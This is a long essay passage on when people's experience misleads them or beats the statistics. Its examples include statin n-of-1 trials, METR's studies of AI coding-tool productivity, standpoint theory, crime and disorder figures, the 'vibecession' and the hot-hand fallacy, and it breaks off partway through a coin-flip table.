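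Sometimes a person's condition before a treatment is a good guide to what it would have been without the treatment. A short-sighted child who puts on her first pair of glasses can suddenly see the leaves on the trees, and her eyes weren't about to improve by themselves. But many illnesses do end by themselves, as pneumonia did for the few patients in James Jackson's hospital register whom doctors had bled little or not at all.

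Other complaints never quite go away but rise and fall, and people are most likely to act when they feel worst. Suppose a woman's joint pain averages 20 on a scale of 100 and usually stays within 10 points of that. One week it reaches 45 and she buys a copper bracelet. If the correlation between one week's pain and the next is 0.3, the best forecast for the following week is 20 + 0.3 × (45 − 20), or about 28, with or without the bracelet. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme reading is usually due in part to temporary bad luck, which seldom lasts into the next reading. Her pain will probably fall by about 17 points in the week after she buys the bracelet, and she can't tell that it would have fallen anyway.

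Expectation can also change how people feel. Someone who expects a tablet to help may feel better after taking it even if it has no active ingredient (the placebo effect), and someone who expects harm may feel worse (the nocebo effect).

### The statin trial

Statins lower cholesterol, but most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects such as aching muscles. Yet in placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants, people on statins reported no more symptoms than people on placebo. A patient whose legs ache whenever she takes the drug may find that hard to accept, and she can ask, as d'Amador did in 1837, how an average applies to an individual patient.

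A team at Imperial College London tried to answer her with an n-of-1 trial, in which one person takes the real treatment and a placebo several times each, in random order, so that researchers can compare how the same person feels on each. *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment* (Wood, Howard and Finegold, 2020) reported the first results of this trial, known as SAMSON, which recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting.

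Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month of the year. Four held statin tablets, four held identical placebos and four were empty. A computer randomized their order, and neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets were statins. Every day the participants scored their symptoms in a smartphone app from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). They could stop taking a month's tablets early if the symptoms became too bad.

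The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. Placebo therefore raised the score by 7.4 points, about 90 per cent of the 8.3-point rise with the statin.

The team had planned to calculate that percentage as a ratio for each patient separately, but some patients felt no worse on statins than on nothing, which meant dividing by numbers near or below zero. The result was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67, too wide to be useful. An independent statistician then advised them to pool the patients first. Changing the main measure during a trial is usually a reason for suspicion, but it matters little here because the three average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio, and the team published both versions.

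The patients were right that the tablets made them feel worse, since their symptoms were about twice as bad in months with tablets as in months without. They were mostly wrong to blame the statin, but the timing of their symptoms had convinced them. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021), the full report of the trial, found that symptoms fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50 per cent of occasions with the statin and 60 per cent with the placebo. A patient who stops the drug, feels better within days, starts again and feels worse has what looks like convincing evidence that the drug is to blame, but she would probably have seen much the same with a placebo.

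Patients who test themselves in this way also tend to stop when they feel worst and restart when they feel well. Regression to the mean will then make stopping look like a cure and restarting look like the cause of their symptoms, even if the tablets do nothing. Two participants show how misleading this can be. One, who had previously found statins intolerable, had almost no symptoms all year. Another had severe symptoms throughout, whether or not the bottle contained tablets.

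The trial doesn't prove that statins never cause symptoms. Patients stopped 21.6 per cent of statin months early and 17.2 per cent of placebo months. That difference could be due to chance or to a real effect of the drug in some people. The trial covered one dose of one statin and only symptoms that start quickly. A larger n-of-1 trial, described in NEJM Journal Watch, gave 200 patients with muscle symptoms three two-month periods on the same drug and three on placebo. According to Howard and colleagues, average symptom scores on the statin and on placebo differed by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

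Six months after SAMSON, half of the participants were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped taking some of their tablets during the trial because of intolerable symptoms. Eighteen others still refused statins because of side effects. Refusing isn't necessarily irrational, since pain caused by expecting side effects is still real.

### Developers who felt faster

Statin patients have to judge a vague bodily feeling. A software developer's judgment of whether a tool saves time might seem more reliable, because a clock can measure the time.

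METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this with AI tools from early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

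Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts had also wrongly predicted a saving, of 39 per cent among economists and 38 per cent among machine-learning specialists.

The developers recorded how long each task took, and their own records differed from their general impression by about 40 percentage points. They could easily record that a job took two hours, but to judge AI's effect they had to compare that with how long the same job would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed. Doing about 15 tasks each changed their estimate by only four points.

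METR studied 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The evidence that the developers misjudged their speed is stronger, because even if the slowdown was only 2 per cent, they were wrong by more than 20 points. Becker and colleagues stress that the slowdown may be specific to experienced people working on large projects they know well, and that better tools could reverse it.

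METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR also regards the data as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

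The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were therefore often missing from the follow-up, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR thinks developers were probably getting more of a speed-up in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The follow-up should change our beliefs about the tools, but it is not evidence that developers in early 2025 were right about the tools they had used.

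It also doesn't make self-reports a good way to measure the gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the increase. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result and lowered their estimates to account for it.

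Because fewer people are willing to work without AI, METR has also tried comparing one model with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making the same program run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That is a large gain over the older model, but it doesn't show how either model compares with using no AI.

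### Testing an effect on yourself

The statin patients reported daily symptom scores and the developers reported a time for each task, and these reports were good enough for researchers to use in a trial. Both groups went wrong when they compared conditions by memory and feel. People can often correct that mistake without a laboratory.

Suppose a woman suspects that afternoon coffee spoils her sleep. For two months she could toss a coin each day to decide whether to drink coffee, record how long she slept, and wait until the end to compare her average sleep with and without it. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on how she feels, a run of bad nights can't lead her to give up coffee just as her sleep was about to improve anyway. Her expectations could still affect her sleep, since she would know what she drank. To prevent that, she would need a friend to make the coffee and secretly choose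 between ordinary and decaffeinated.

If her sleep varies by about 40 minutes from night to night, comparing 30 nights of each kind will reliably reveal only a difference of more than about 20 minutes. She is unlikely to have sensed a smaller difference on her own.

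## Whether people who have lived through something know it better

The statin patients and the software developers had lived through the events they were judging and still got the cause wrong. Some philosophers nevertheless think that, on certain subjects, people who have lived through something usually know more than people who haven't. Their main example is how a society treats its disadvantaged members.

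### Standpoint theory

Philosophers call this view standpoint theory. It goes back to Karl Marx, who thought workers were better placed than factory owners to see how the owners exploited them. Feminist scholars, including Nancy Hartsock, adapted the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. Tilton and Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* summarises Hartsock's argument. She held that women could see more easily than men that society enforced women's role, because society punished women who stepped out of it and men had less reason to question an arrangement that suited them.

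Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

1. Social position affects what people know, because it affects what happens to them and which concepts they have for it.
2. Some disadvantaged positions give people an advantage in understanding that disadvantage.
3. A standpoint, meaning a critical understanding of how power shapes people's lives and beliefs, takes work to achieve. Nobody gets one just by belonging to a group.

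Few dispute that social position affects knowledge. An architect who can walk and has to make a city block accessible would be wise to consult someone who uses a wheelchair. Toole explains this kind of advantage with an idea from the philosophy of disagreement. Two friends who always work out the restaurant bill in their heads, and have been right equally often, are "epistemic peers" on that question. If one gets $43 and the other $45, neither is more likely to be right. But if one has drunk too much wine or hasn't looked at the bill, the other has an advantage. In general, a person has an advantage on a question if she is more likely to get it right because she has more evidence or reasons better with it, and how much she has suffered doesn't settle whether she does.

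### Why a disadvantaged position might help

The simplest argument that people who have lived through something know it better is that they see more of it. Tilton and Toole say that if you want to know whether a club's members are racist before you join, you are better off asking the members of colour. Suppose that in a racist club, a member of colour has a 2 per cent chance of hearing a racist remark at each weekly meeting, and a white member has a 0.2 per cent chance. After 50 meetings, 64 per cent of the members of colour will have heard one, but only about 10 per cent of the white members will.

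If a white member has never heard a racist remark there, that is therefore almost no evidence that nobody makes them. The same problem applies to Bryan Caplan's claim that everyday life shows racism to be rare. A member of colour who has never heard one provides better evidence, because that is nearly three times as likely if nobody there makes such remarks (100 per cent) as if somebody does (36 per cent). So exposure matters most when people report hearing nothing, because an honest report of hearing a racist remark is good evidence whoever it comes from.

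People at risk also have a stronger motive to notice. A woman whose colleague gropes people has to learn his habits, while his friends don't have to and may prefer not to know. But a strong motive can also produce false alarms. Suppose an alert woman and a complacent man hear the same 110 remarks, ten of which are insults. She catches nine of the insults but also takes offence at 20 innocent remarks, while he catches three and takes offence at two innocent ones. Only 31 per cent of the remarks she objects to are insults, against 60 per cent of his. These numbers are invented, and real ones might favour her on both counts, but they show how someone can notice more insults and still be wrong in a larger share of her objections.

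A third argument is that people with little power have to understand the lives of the powerful as well as their own. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, quote the writer bell hooks on growing up black in a small Kentucky town: "We looked both from the outside in and from the inside out". A maid has to predict what will annoy her employer, who can manage without knowing much about her. This gives us good reason to think she understands her employer's temper, but no reason to expect her to know how he makes his money.

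Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, used computer simulations to show that a marginalised group could gain several advantages in knowledge without any special insight. In these models, the dominant group ignores or discounts what the marginalised group reports, while the marginalised group takes full account of what both groups report. For example, if each group makes 500 observations and the dominant group ignores the other's, the marginalised group has 1,000 to learn from. How far this applies to real groups depends on whether they share information this unequally.

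### Experience that people have to work on

Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University, had no name for what an eminent scientist there kept doing to her. He would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started using the stairs, developed back and neck pains, asked for a transfer and finally quit. When an official asked why, she was ashamed and said her reasons were personal, so she got no unemployment benefit. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) retells her story from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who argues that women like Wood lacked a concept for what had happened to them. The concept of sexual harassment emerged when women compared their experiences and saw what they had in common.

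Toole calls this process consciousness-raising and compares it to a doctor's training, because both teach people concepts that help them notice things and draw better conclusions from them. The law professor López, in *Experiential Expertise in Law*, also thinks experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. She says visiting a prison doesn't make someone an expert on prisons, just as taking a flower-arranging class doesn't make someone a botanist. She has written with two men sentenced to life without parole, and she attributes their expertise both to their imprisonment and to decades of reading and reflecting with other prisoners.

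This also answers an old objection, that standpoint theorists must believe that all women share some experience. Women's lives differ a great deal by race, class and much else, but women who compare their experiences can learn from the differences. However, if a standpoint comes from training, then belonging to a disadvantaged group is neither necessary nor sufficient for having one, as Toole accepts. A man could acquire a feminist standpoint, and many women might lack one. Tilton and Toole reply that disadvantage still matters because the training starts from the lives of disadvantaged people, whoever undergoes it.

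The comparison with doctors has a weakness, though. Toole leaves open how to tell who has achieved a standpoint, and López says she can easily recognise her co-authors as experts but has struggled to explain exactly what their expertise is. François Broussais's followers had training too, and it taught them to see inflamed organs in every fever and treat patients with leeches. People who compare experiences can discover a real pattern or persuade each other of one that isn't there. Wood's case was a discovery because anyone could check that men cornered women at work and that women changed their habits or left their jobs because of it.

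### Whether outsiders can catch up

The philosopher Lidal Dror thinks that oppressed people usually do know more about their oppression, but only because they tend to have more relevant experience and more motivation. Dror thinks others could learn the same things if they tried. Vanello describes Dror's thought experiment about Jane, a white expert on the black civil rights movement who knows every fact about the oppression of black Americans but doesn't know how racial discrimination feels to a black woman. Dror argues that Jane can still understand how racism operates as well as anyone, because that depends on how people are treated and not on how it feels. Dror makes an exception for claims that are true because of how someone feels, such as the claim that a remark was hurtful.

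It follows that privileged people have less of an excuse for their ignorance. If only black people could understand racism, nobody could blame white people for failing to.

Vanello grants that outsiders can learn to explain why oppression is wrong and to recognise it in new places. But someone who has been harassed also has to make sense of herself as a person to whom this happened. Vanello argues that the pain of doing this is part of what makes harassment wrong, so the victim understands an aspect of the wrong that others can grasp only partly, by listening to her. Walter and Mossner go further and argue that some knowledge of how oppression works is fundamentally emotional, so outsiders cannot have it, even in principle. They point to women who feel uneasy about a sexist "compliment" although they believe they ought to be flattered.

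Such unease can be the first sign that something is wrong, before the woman can say what it is. But people also feel uneasy when nothing is wrong. And once she has worked out what bothered her, she can explain much of it to a man. The argument is strongest when it is about what mistreatment is like and how much it hurts. Jane could know from the records how many restaurants refused to serve black customers in 1950 without ever having felt what it was like to be turned away.

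### Scott's objection

Some historians went further than the standpoint theorists and treated experience as a foundation, because they thought nothing could be truer than a person's own account of what she lived through. The historian Scott (1991) objected in *The Evidence of Experience* that experience is "always already an interpretation", so it needs explaining itself and can't be the foundation for explaining everything else.

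Scott's main example is the novelist Samuel Delany's memoir of his first visit to a New York bathhouse in 1963. Delany saw a gym-sized room full of men having sex under dim blue bulbs. He wrote that he concluded from this that there were millions of gay men, contrary to the 1950s picture of homosexuals as isolated perverts. He was surely right about the number, but he couldn't have seen millions of men in one room. Scott thinks he exchanged one interpretation for another, and that historians should ask where such interpretations come from. She quotes the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who said that people in Jamaica learned to think of themselves as black only in the 1970s, after living there for centuries without calling themselves that.

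Experience can be interpreted and still be accurate. The driver interprets very little when he says that the officer shouted at him, but much more when he says "he stopped me because of my race." Scott's objection is therefore strongest against the larger claims people base on their experience. It also gives no reason to prefer statistics, since someone has to decide who is classed as black or homosexual before counting them.

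Scott also makes the stronger claim that experience is a linguistic event that doesn't happen outside established meanings. *In Defense of Experience* (2020), published in the feminist journal *Hypatia*, criticizes the consequences Scott draws from this as philosophically and politically problematic. Wood's story also poses a difficulty for the claim, because she took the stairs to avoid the scientist even though she had no name for what he was doing. Scott could reply that Wood still understood his behavior through the ideas she did have, such as shame, and that her answer to the official shows how much those ideas governed what she could report.

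### Reports that get too little credit

Some people can describe what they have lived through, but their listeners don't believe them. Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* introduced the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a listener gives a report too little credit because of prejudice about the speaker. One of her examples comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in Alabama convicts a black man, Tom Robinson, of rape. His accuser's injuries suggest a left-handed attacker and Robinson's left arm is useless, but the jurors won't take his word over a white woman's.

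The jurors needed to believe Robinson as much as they would have believed a white man with the same story and the same injured arm, without giving him extra credit for being black. Under Fricker's remedy, a listener who suspects himself of prejudice should raise his trust to about where it would have been without the prejudice. If he thinks a man's report is 80 per cent likely to be true but puts a woman's at 50, and nothing relevant distinguishes them, he should raise hers to 80. Raising it to 95 would be a new mistake.

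Some reports do deserve more credit than others, but for a different reason. Tilton and Toole would give "special weight" to disadvantaged people's testimony on matters their disadvantage bears on, because they are likely to have seen more. This is the same argument as the one about the club, and it gives no reason to trust them more on unrelated matters such as the weather.

### Patients as experts by experience

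Mental health care is a hard case, because an illness that affects the mind may also affect a patient's testimony. Bergqvist, Crepaz-Keay and Wilde (2023), in the *Introduction* to a Royal Institute of Philosophy volume, describe "experts by experience" as people who have used health or social care services, or have cared for someone who does. They say that scientific methods are necessary to good care but not sufficient, partly because patients differ in what they value. They add that stigma leads others to see people with psychiatric diagnoses as irrational, dangerous or untruthful. They see patients' knowledge as complementing traditional science rather than replacing it. They also ask whether people can judge a condition impartially when it affects the mind they are judging with.

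In *Epistemic Injustice and the Psychiatrist* (2023), the psychiatrists Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim respond to the charge of injustice. They accept that psychiatrists can wrong patients by disbelieving them, but think most such accusations against their profession are unfounded. They say psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them and ought to trust it, except in special circumstances.

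Suppose a man with schizophrenia tells his psychiatrist that his tablets leave him too drowsy to read to his daughter, that a neighbour is poisoning his water, and that his chest has hurt since Sunday. She has good reason to believe him about the drowsiness. She can fairly doubt the poisoning, because false beliefs of this sort are a common symptom of his illness and very few people poison their neighbours. But she would wrong him by dismissing the chest pain too, because people with schizophrenia also get heart disease. To treat him fairly, she has to judge each claim on the evidence about it instead of doubting everything he says.

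Someone who has spent years supporting other patients will know more about how often a drug makes people drowsy than a patient who has only taken it, though that knowledge comes mostly from people who look for support. Similarly, a hospital that wants an expert by experience on a committee will tend to get someone well enough to attend and confident enough to speak.

### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Táíwò argues in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that this kind of selection undermines the habit of deferring to whichever member of a disadvantaged group is present. A journalist once offered him a story she had been planning, because she had no idea what it was like to be black. She had in mind people from poor, segregated neighbourhoods. Táíwò is black, but he is a professor and didn't grow up in such a neighbourhood. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the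 phone together.

Táíwò's background shows how strong the selection can be. His parents came to the United States from Nigeria under immigration rules that favoured skilled workers. He reports that about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. An American who wants to know about poverty in Nigeria is far more likely to meet one of these graduates than one of the Nigerians living in poverty.

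*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* points out that group membership can still be a useful clue to advantages that nobody can observe directly. But Helen could have asked Táíwò where he grew up instead of relying on his group membership.

Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that philosophers who aren't marginalised should defer to marginalised people's moral testimony about their own experiences, and should keep discussing such questions with them from a position of trust. Tilton and Toole object to accepting a judgement without asking for the reasons behind it. In their example, a non-binary person says it is harmful to mark gender-neutral toilets with mermaids or aliens. A colleague who just accepts this won't be able to explain the harm to anyone else or recognise a similar one elsewhere. Deference also can't settle much when members of the same group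 disagree.

Táíwò prefers the approach residents took in Flint, Michigan, after the city changed its water supply in April 2014. Within a month, residents reported that the water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental department, which had fifty scientists, said it was safe, and later published a report showing lead within the legal limit, having left out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with outside scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and proved the report wrong. The state eventually agreed to a $600 million settlement.

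Nobody can see, taste or smell lead in water, so the residents couldn't have known from experience how much there was. But their experience gave them a good reason to test, and it took those better measurements to show that the official statistics were wrong.

### Which claims conflict with statistics

Most of what standpoint theorists say is compatible with statistics and could improve them. If disadvantaged people see more of what happens to them, a researcher studying racism in clubs should survey enough members of colour. Comparing experiences can also reveal something new to count. Wood gave "personal" as her reason for leaving, and an official who took such answers at face value could not have counted the women who left their jobs because of harassment.

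In Toole's example, people who know the word "colorism", meaning prejudice against darker skin, are more likely to notice that light-skinned black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones. Anyone can check that difference in frequency by counting covers. Knowing the concept helps people see what to look for, but it would not be a reason to reject a count that showed no difference.

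Claims about what an experience is like don't conflict with statistics either, since a survey of how people feel consists of their own reports. A conflict arises when someone treats belonging to a group as a reason to overrule good evidence about how common something is or what causes it. If the non-binary person says that the mermaid on the door hurts most non-binary people, a survey could prove them wrong, and a colleague who has agreed to defer to them would have to ignore the survey.

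## How statistics can miss what people experience

Flint's official figures on lead were wrong because the state had left out two contaminated samples. Complete figures can also mislead. They may measure the wrong thing or relate to a different question from the one people are asking. An average may hide a problem that only some people have, and an analyst's mistake may go unnoticed for thirty years.

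### Ten minutes on hold

Early in Amazon's history, managers at a weekly business review saw a figure showing that customers who phoned for help waited less than 60 seconds, although many customers complained of much longer waits. While the head of customer service was defending the figure, the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the helpline. As he remembers it in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, everyone in the room then waited in silence for more than ten minutes.

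Bezos tells the story to illustrate his saying that "when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right". In his view, the data in such cases are usually accurate but measure the wrong thing. He doesn't explain what Amazon had been measuring, but an accurate figure could be so far off if it averaged over hours instead of callers. Suppose a helpline takes ten calls an hour for 23 hours of the day and answers each after ten seconds. In the remaining hour, 500 people call and each waits ten minutes. The average of the 24 hourly waiting times is about 35 seconds, but the average wait per caller is nearly seven minutes, because more than two thirds of the callers phoned in the bad hour.

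One phone call was strong evidence at that meeting because almost any call would have been short if the figure was right. Suppose one caller in a hundred waits ten minutes if the figure is right, and one in two does if the complaints are right. A ten-minute wait is then 50 times as likely if the complaints are right. The call was also better evidence because Bezos dialled when the subject came up, without knowing how long the queue was. The complaints alone were weaker evidence, since a company with a million callers will hear from an unlucky few even if its service is excellent.

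The story is much weaker evidence that complaints are "usually" right. Testing that would mean checking every occasion when complaints and figures conflicted to see which were right. Bezos would probably not be telling the story if someone had answered the phone after 20 seconds. There are also plenty of cases where the figures were right, including the software developers who felt faster when timing showed they were slower. But the developers were judging the effect of a tool. The maxim is most plausible for complaints like those of Amazon's customers, who were reporting how long they had waited, which anyone can time.

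Bezos's own explanation is more cautious than the saying. He adds that you should examine the data rather than just follow the anecdotes, and that a company can't do without metrics. He worries that someone will choose a number to stand for customer happiness, the world will change, and ten years later managers will still be chasing the number without knowing why anyone chose it. This is good advice about when to check a metric, but people who quote him often want more from it.

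### Crime and disorder

One of them was a San Francisco resident who commented in 2026 on *Record Low Crime Rates Are Real*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander reports that the US murder rate the year before may have been the lowest in the country's history, and that other crimes were at their lowest in about 50 years.

The resident who saw two thefts at her station could object that the police only count what people report. Alexander has three answers to this:

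- A government survey asks a representative sample of 240,000 people whether they have been victims of crime, so it doesn't depend on the police, and its results have mostly matched police figures.
- Insurers won't pay for a stolen car without a police report, so owners report car thefts even if they expect nothing from the police, and car theft has fallen about as much as other crimes.
- Murders seldom escape notice, and they have fallen too.

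The police figures fell steeply from 2023, but the victim survey showed a smaller fall and in 2024 was still above its 2019 low.

Some people think murder has fallen only because surgeons now save victims who would once have died. Between 1960 and 1999, recorded serious assaults rose fivefold while murders only doubled, and one influential study attributed the gap to better medicine. But people had also become more likely to report assaults, and the police more likely to class them as serious. In the victim survey, which avoids both problems, assaults rose at about the same rate as murders. There is also evidence that wounds later got worse as treatment improved. The share of gunshot patients with three or more wounds rose from 13 to 22 per cent between 2000 and 2011. Alexander admits that it looks suspicious for worse wounds and better treatment to cancel out so neatly.

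A San Francisco resident commenting on Astral Codex Ten described people selling stolen goods on blankets beside a train station, others injecting heroin in full view, and a pharmacy that now locks up its stock. None of this was happening 20 years earlier. The commenter quoted Bezos and said the statistics were wrong, but later accepted that murder and car theft had fallen and said that "crime" means something else to most people. Someone could walk past all this every day and still correctly report in a victim survey that nobody had robbed or attacked them, so the survey is a poor answer to this complaint.

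The commenter proposed finding statistics that match the public's perception and working back from them to a definition of crime. That would make the perception impossible to refute, because with enough statistics to choose from, some will always be rising. A fairer method is to list people's complaints first and then look up the data on each one. Alexander did this the next day in *Crime As Proxy For Disorder*, on Astral Codex Ten.

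| Complaint | What the figures show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Litter | Roadside litter down 80% since 1969; "acceptably clean" streets in New York up from about 70% in the 1970s to over 90% | The trend since 2010 is unclear |
| Graffiti | Down in New York since the 1970s | No good national data; reports of recent increases in Los Angeles and San Francisco |
| Shoplifting | Up by 20 to 33% from its low in the mid-2000s, but below the 1990s | Shops don't report every theft |
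| Homelessness | Up about 25% from its low, and level with the 1990s | |
| Tent encampments | Below the pre-pandemic level in San Francisco | The city's count starts in 2019 |

Alexander concludes that disorder has probably followed crime, rising until about 1990, falling until 2020 and then rising a little. Much of the increase people feel therefore doesn't appear in the figures. But these figures are much less reliable than the murder count, so they are weaker evidence than a record low for murder. The shoplifting numbers depend heavily on whether shops call the police. Two stores in San Francisco nearly doubled the city's total when they briefly changed their reporting policy. A survey by a retail trade group, which was hoping to find a surge, found that losses rose only about 20 per cent between 2004 and 2022. Locked cabinets may be part of the reason. If they work, customers face the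 inconvenience every day, but the prevented thefts are never counted.

Nobody seems to have counted the stolen goods on sale at that one station over 20 years, so the commenter's memory may be the best evidence about it. Alexander agrees that San Francisco got worse in many ways. But that memory is poor evidence about the rest of the city or the country. Someone replied that a nice local park where they now take their children was full of heroin needles 20 years ago.

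Another reader explained how a fall in the total can feel like a rise. Suppose a city has 100 murders one year, all in a district you avoid, and the next year has 80 there and 10 in your neighbourhood. The total has fallen by 10 per cent, but your neighbourhood has gone from no murders to 10.

People can also see more disorder because they move to where it is. Alexander suggests that many white Americans left the cities in the 1960s, just as cheap packaging and spray paint were filling them with litter and graffiti, and that their families first saw the result after moving back around 2000. If so, people who write for newspapers could see more disorder even as it fell almost everywhere. He has no data to test this. He also suggests that people look for today's problems in the past, don't find them, and forget past problems such as horse manure and tobacco smoke.

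Some readers accused Alexander of what he calls a malicious streetlight effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Malicious Streetlight Effects Vs. "Directional Correctness"* describes this as answering a valid complaint by disproving a similar claim that is easier to disprove. In his example from the 2016 election, some people complained that illegal immigration across the southern border was near a record high, and a journalist replied that few Mexicans were crossing illegally. That was true, but more people from Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador were crossing instead. Alexander says that counting them put the total near a record, which is doubtful because the Border Patrol made about four times as many arrests there in 2000 as in 2016. Even so, the journalist's reply covered only Mexicans, while the complaint was about all illegal crossings.

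The opposite trick is to exaggerate and then, when someone objects, defend the claim as "directionally correct". Alexander's posts responded to real exaggerations, such as a political blog's claim that murder had risen at least fortyfold since 1931 after adjusting for better medicine. He sees no good way to correct such claims without seeming to dismiss people who are upset about something else.

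One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask whether the person complaining would have accepted the statistic if it had gone the other way. Someone who would have quoted a rising murder rate as proof that crime is out of control can't dismiss a falling one as irrelevant. The San Francisco commenter began by saying that the police figures were wrong. Alexander's evidence was a proper answer to that claim, but not to the complaint about the station.

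### A good economy that feels bad

The economics writer Kyla Scanlon coined the word "vibecession" in 2022 for a period when economic data look fairly good but people feel as if they are in a recession. She warned that such gloom could be self-fulfilling. In a review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looks for what the data might be missing.

He starts from a large gap between how Americans feel about the economy and what they earn. The main American index of consumer sentiment fell sharply in the pandemic and was still very low when he wrote, even after adding about five points to correct for a change in the survey's method. Yet the median household earned about a third more, after inflation, than in the baby boomers' heyday. Gains by a few billionaires can't explain this, because the median is the income of the household in the middle. Younger generations also earn more than the boomers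 did at the same age, and over the past decade the poorest fifth gained the most in relative terms.

Housing is the most likely example of something these averages hide. By Alexander's calculation, mortgage payments have roughly doubled since 2021. Suppose a street has ten identical houses, and nine of the owners each borrowed $400,000 over 30 years at 3 per cent and pay $1,686 a month. The tenth buys after prices have risen by 30 per cent and interest rates have reached 7 per cent, and she pays $3,460. The average payment on the street rises only about a tenth, to roughly $1,860, but a new buyer pays about twice what the neighbours pay.

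The official measure of inflation treats the cost of owning a home as the rent the owner would have to pay for it, so it understates the rise in the cost of buying when mortgage payments rise faster than rents. A 30-year-old woman who says she can't afford a house like her parents' may therefore be right, even though the figures for income and inflation are accurate.

But housing costs can't easily explain all the gloom. Alexander remembers young people complaining well before 2020, when mortgage payments were the lowest in decades, that they had been shut out of buying homes. Even recent payments are no higher than in the 1980s, when interest rates were very high. Many of those who complain most are renters. Rents have risen 30 per cent since 1985 after inflation, but incomes have risen too, and rent as a share of pay has gone up by only about a tenth since the early 2010s.

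His argument about timing depends on his memory of the 2010s, which he admits may be wrong because the sentiment index didn't collapse until the pandemic. If his memory is wrong, more expensive housing and the brief fall in real wages after the pandemic explain more than he says they do.

National averages also hide differences between cities. By Alexander's figures, someone who would spend 30 per cent of their income on rent in Boston might spend 58 per cent in New York. Ambitious young people increasingly move to a few such cities, and many of those who write about the economy live there. Their high living costs may be real but untypical of the country.

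Another possibility is that people get the same results as their parents did but have to work harder for them. Suppose 1,000 graduates compete for 1,000 jobs. If applying takes an afternoon, each might send five applications and get four rejections before everyone has a job. If applying takes one click, each might send 200 and get 199 rejections. The same people could end up in the same jobs on the same pay, and income and employment statistics would not change, but the graduates who sent 200 applications would have had a miserable year. Alexander thinks something like this has happened with jobs, college admissions and even dating. He also sees a problem with the theory: people complain that they aren't succeeding, not that success took too much work. He guesses that someone with a master's degree and five internships expects an unusually good job and experiences an ordinary one as failure.

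Other explanations are weaker. Total household debt has risen from about $13 trillion to $16 trillion since 2001 after inflation, but the population has grown too. Inequality has been roughly flat for a decade. People under 35 hold about 4 per cent of the country's wealth, down from 11 per cent thirty years ago, but that is largely because there are now more old people for each young one, and people probably wouldn't notice it in daily life. Alexander thinks increasingly negative news, which is a biased sample of events, accounts for some of what remains unexplained, but nobody has shown how much.

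He finds it harder to believe that people are wrong about this than about crime, since they learn about crime from television and about the economy from their own lives. But a woman who says that half her pay goes on rent knows that from her own life. If she says that she would have been better off in 1985, she is comparing her life with one she never led, which she knows about only from her parents and from films. She is in much the same position as the developers who had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

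### The hot hand

Basketball players, coaches and fans have long believed that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief in the "hot hand". They had 26 players from Cornell University's teams take about 100 shots each, from a distance at which each player would make roughly half. The players made 49 per cent of the shots that followed three or more hits in a row and 45 per cent of those that followed three or more misses, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The psychologists concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Most researchers agreed for about thirty years, though players and coaches did not.

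In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, the economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) found a mistake in the method. They begin with a man who flips a fair coin and, every time he gets heads, writes down the result of the next flip. He expects half of the results he writes down to be heads. If he flips three times, there are eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Flips he writes down | Share that are heads |
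|---|---|---|
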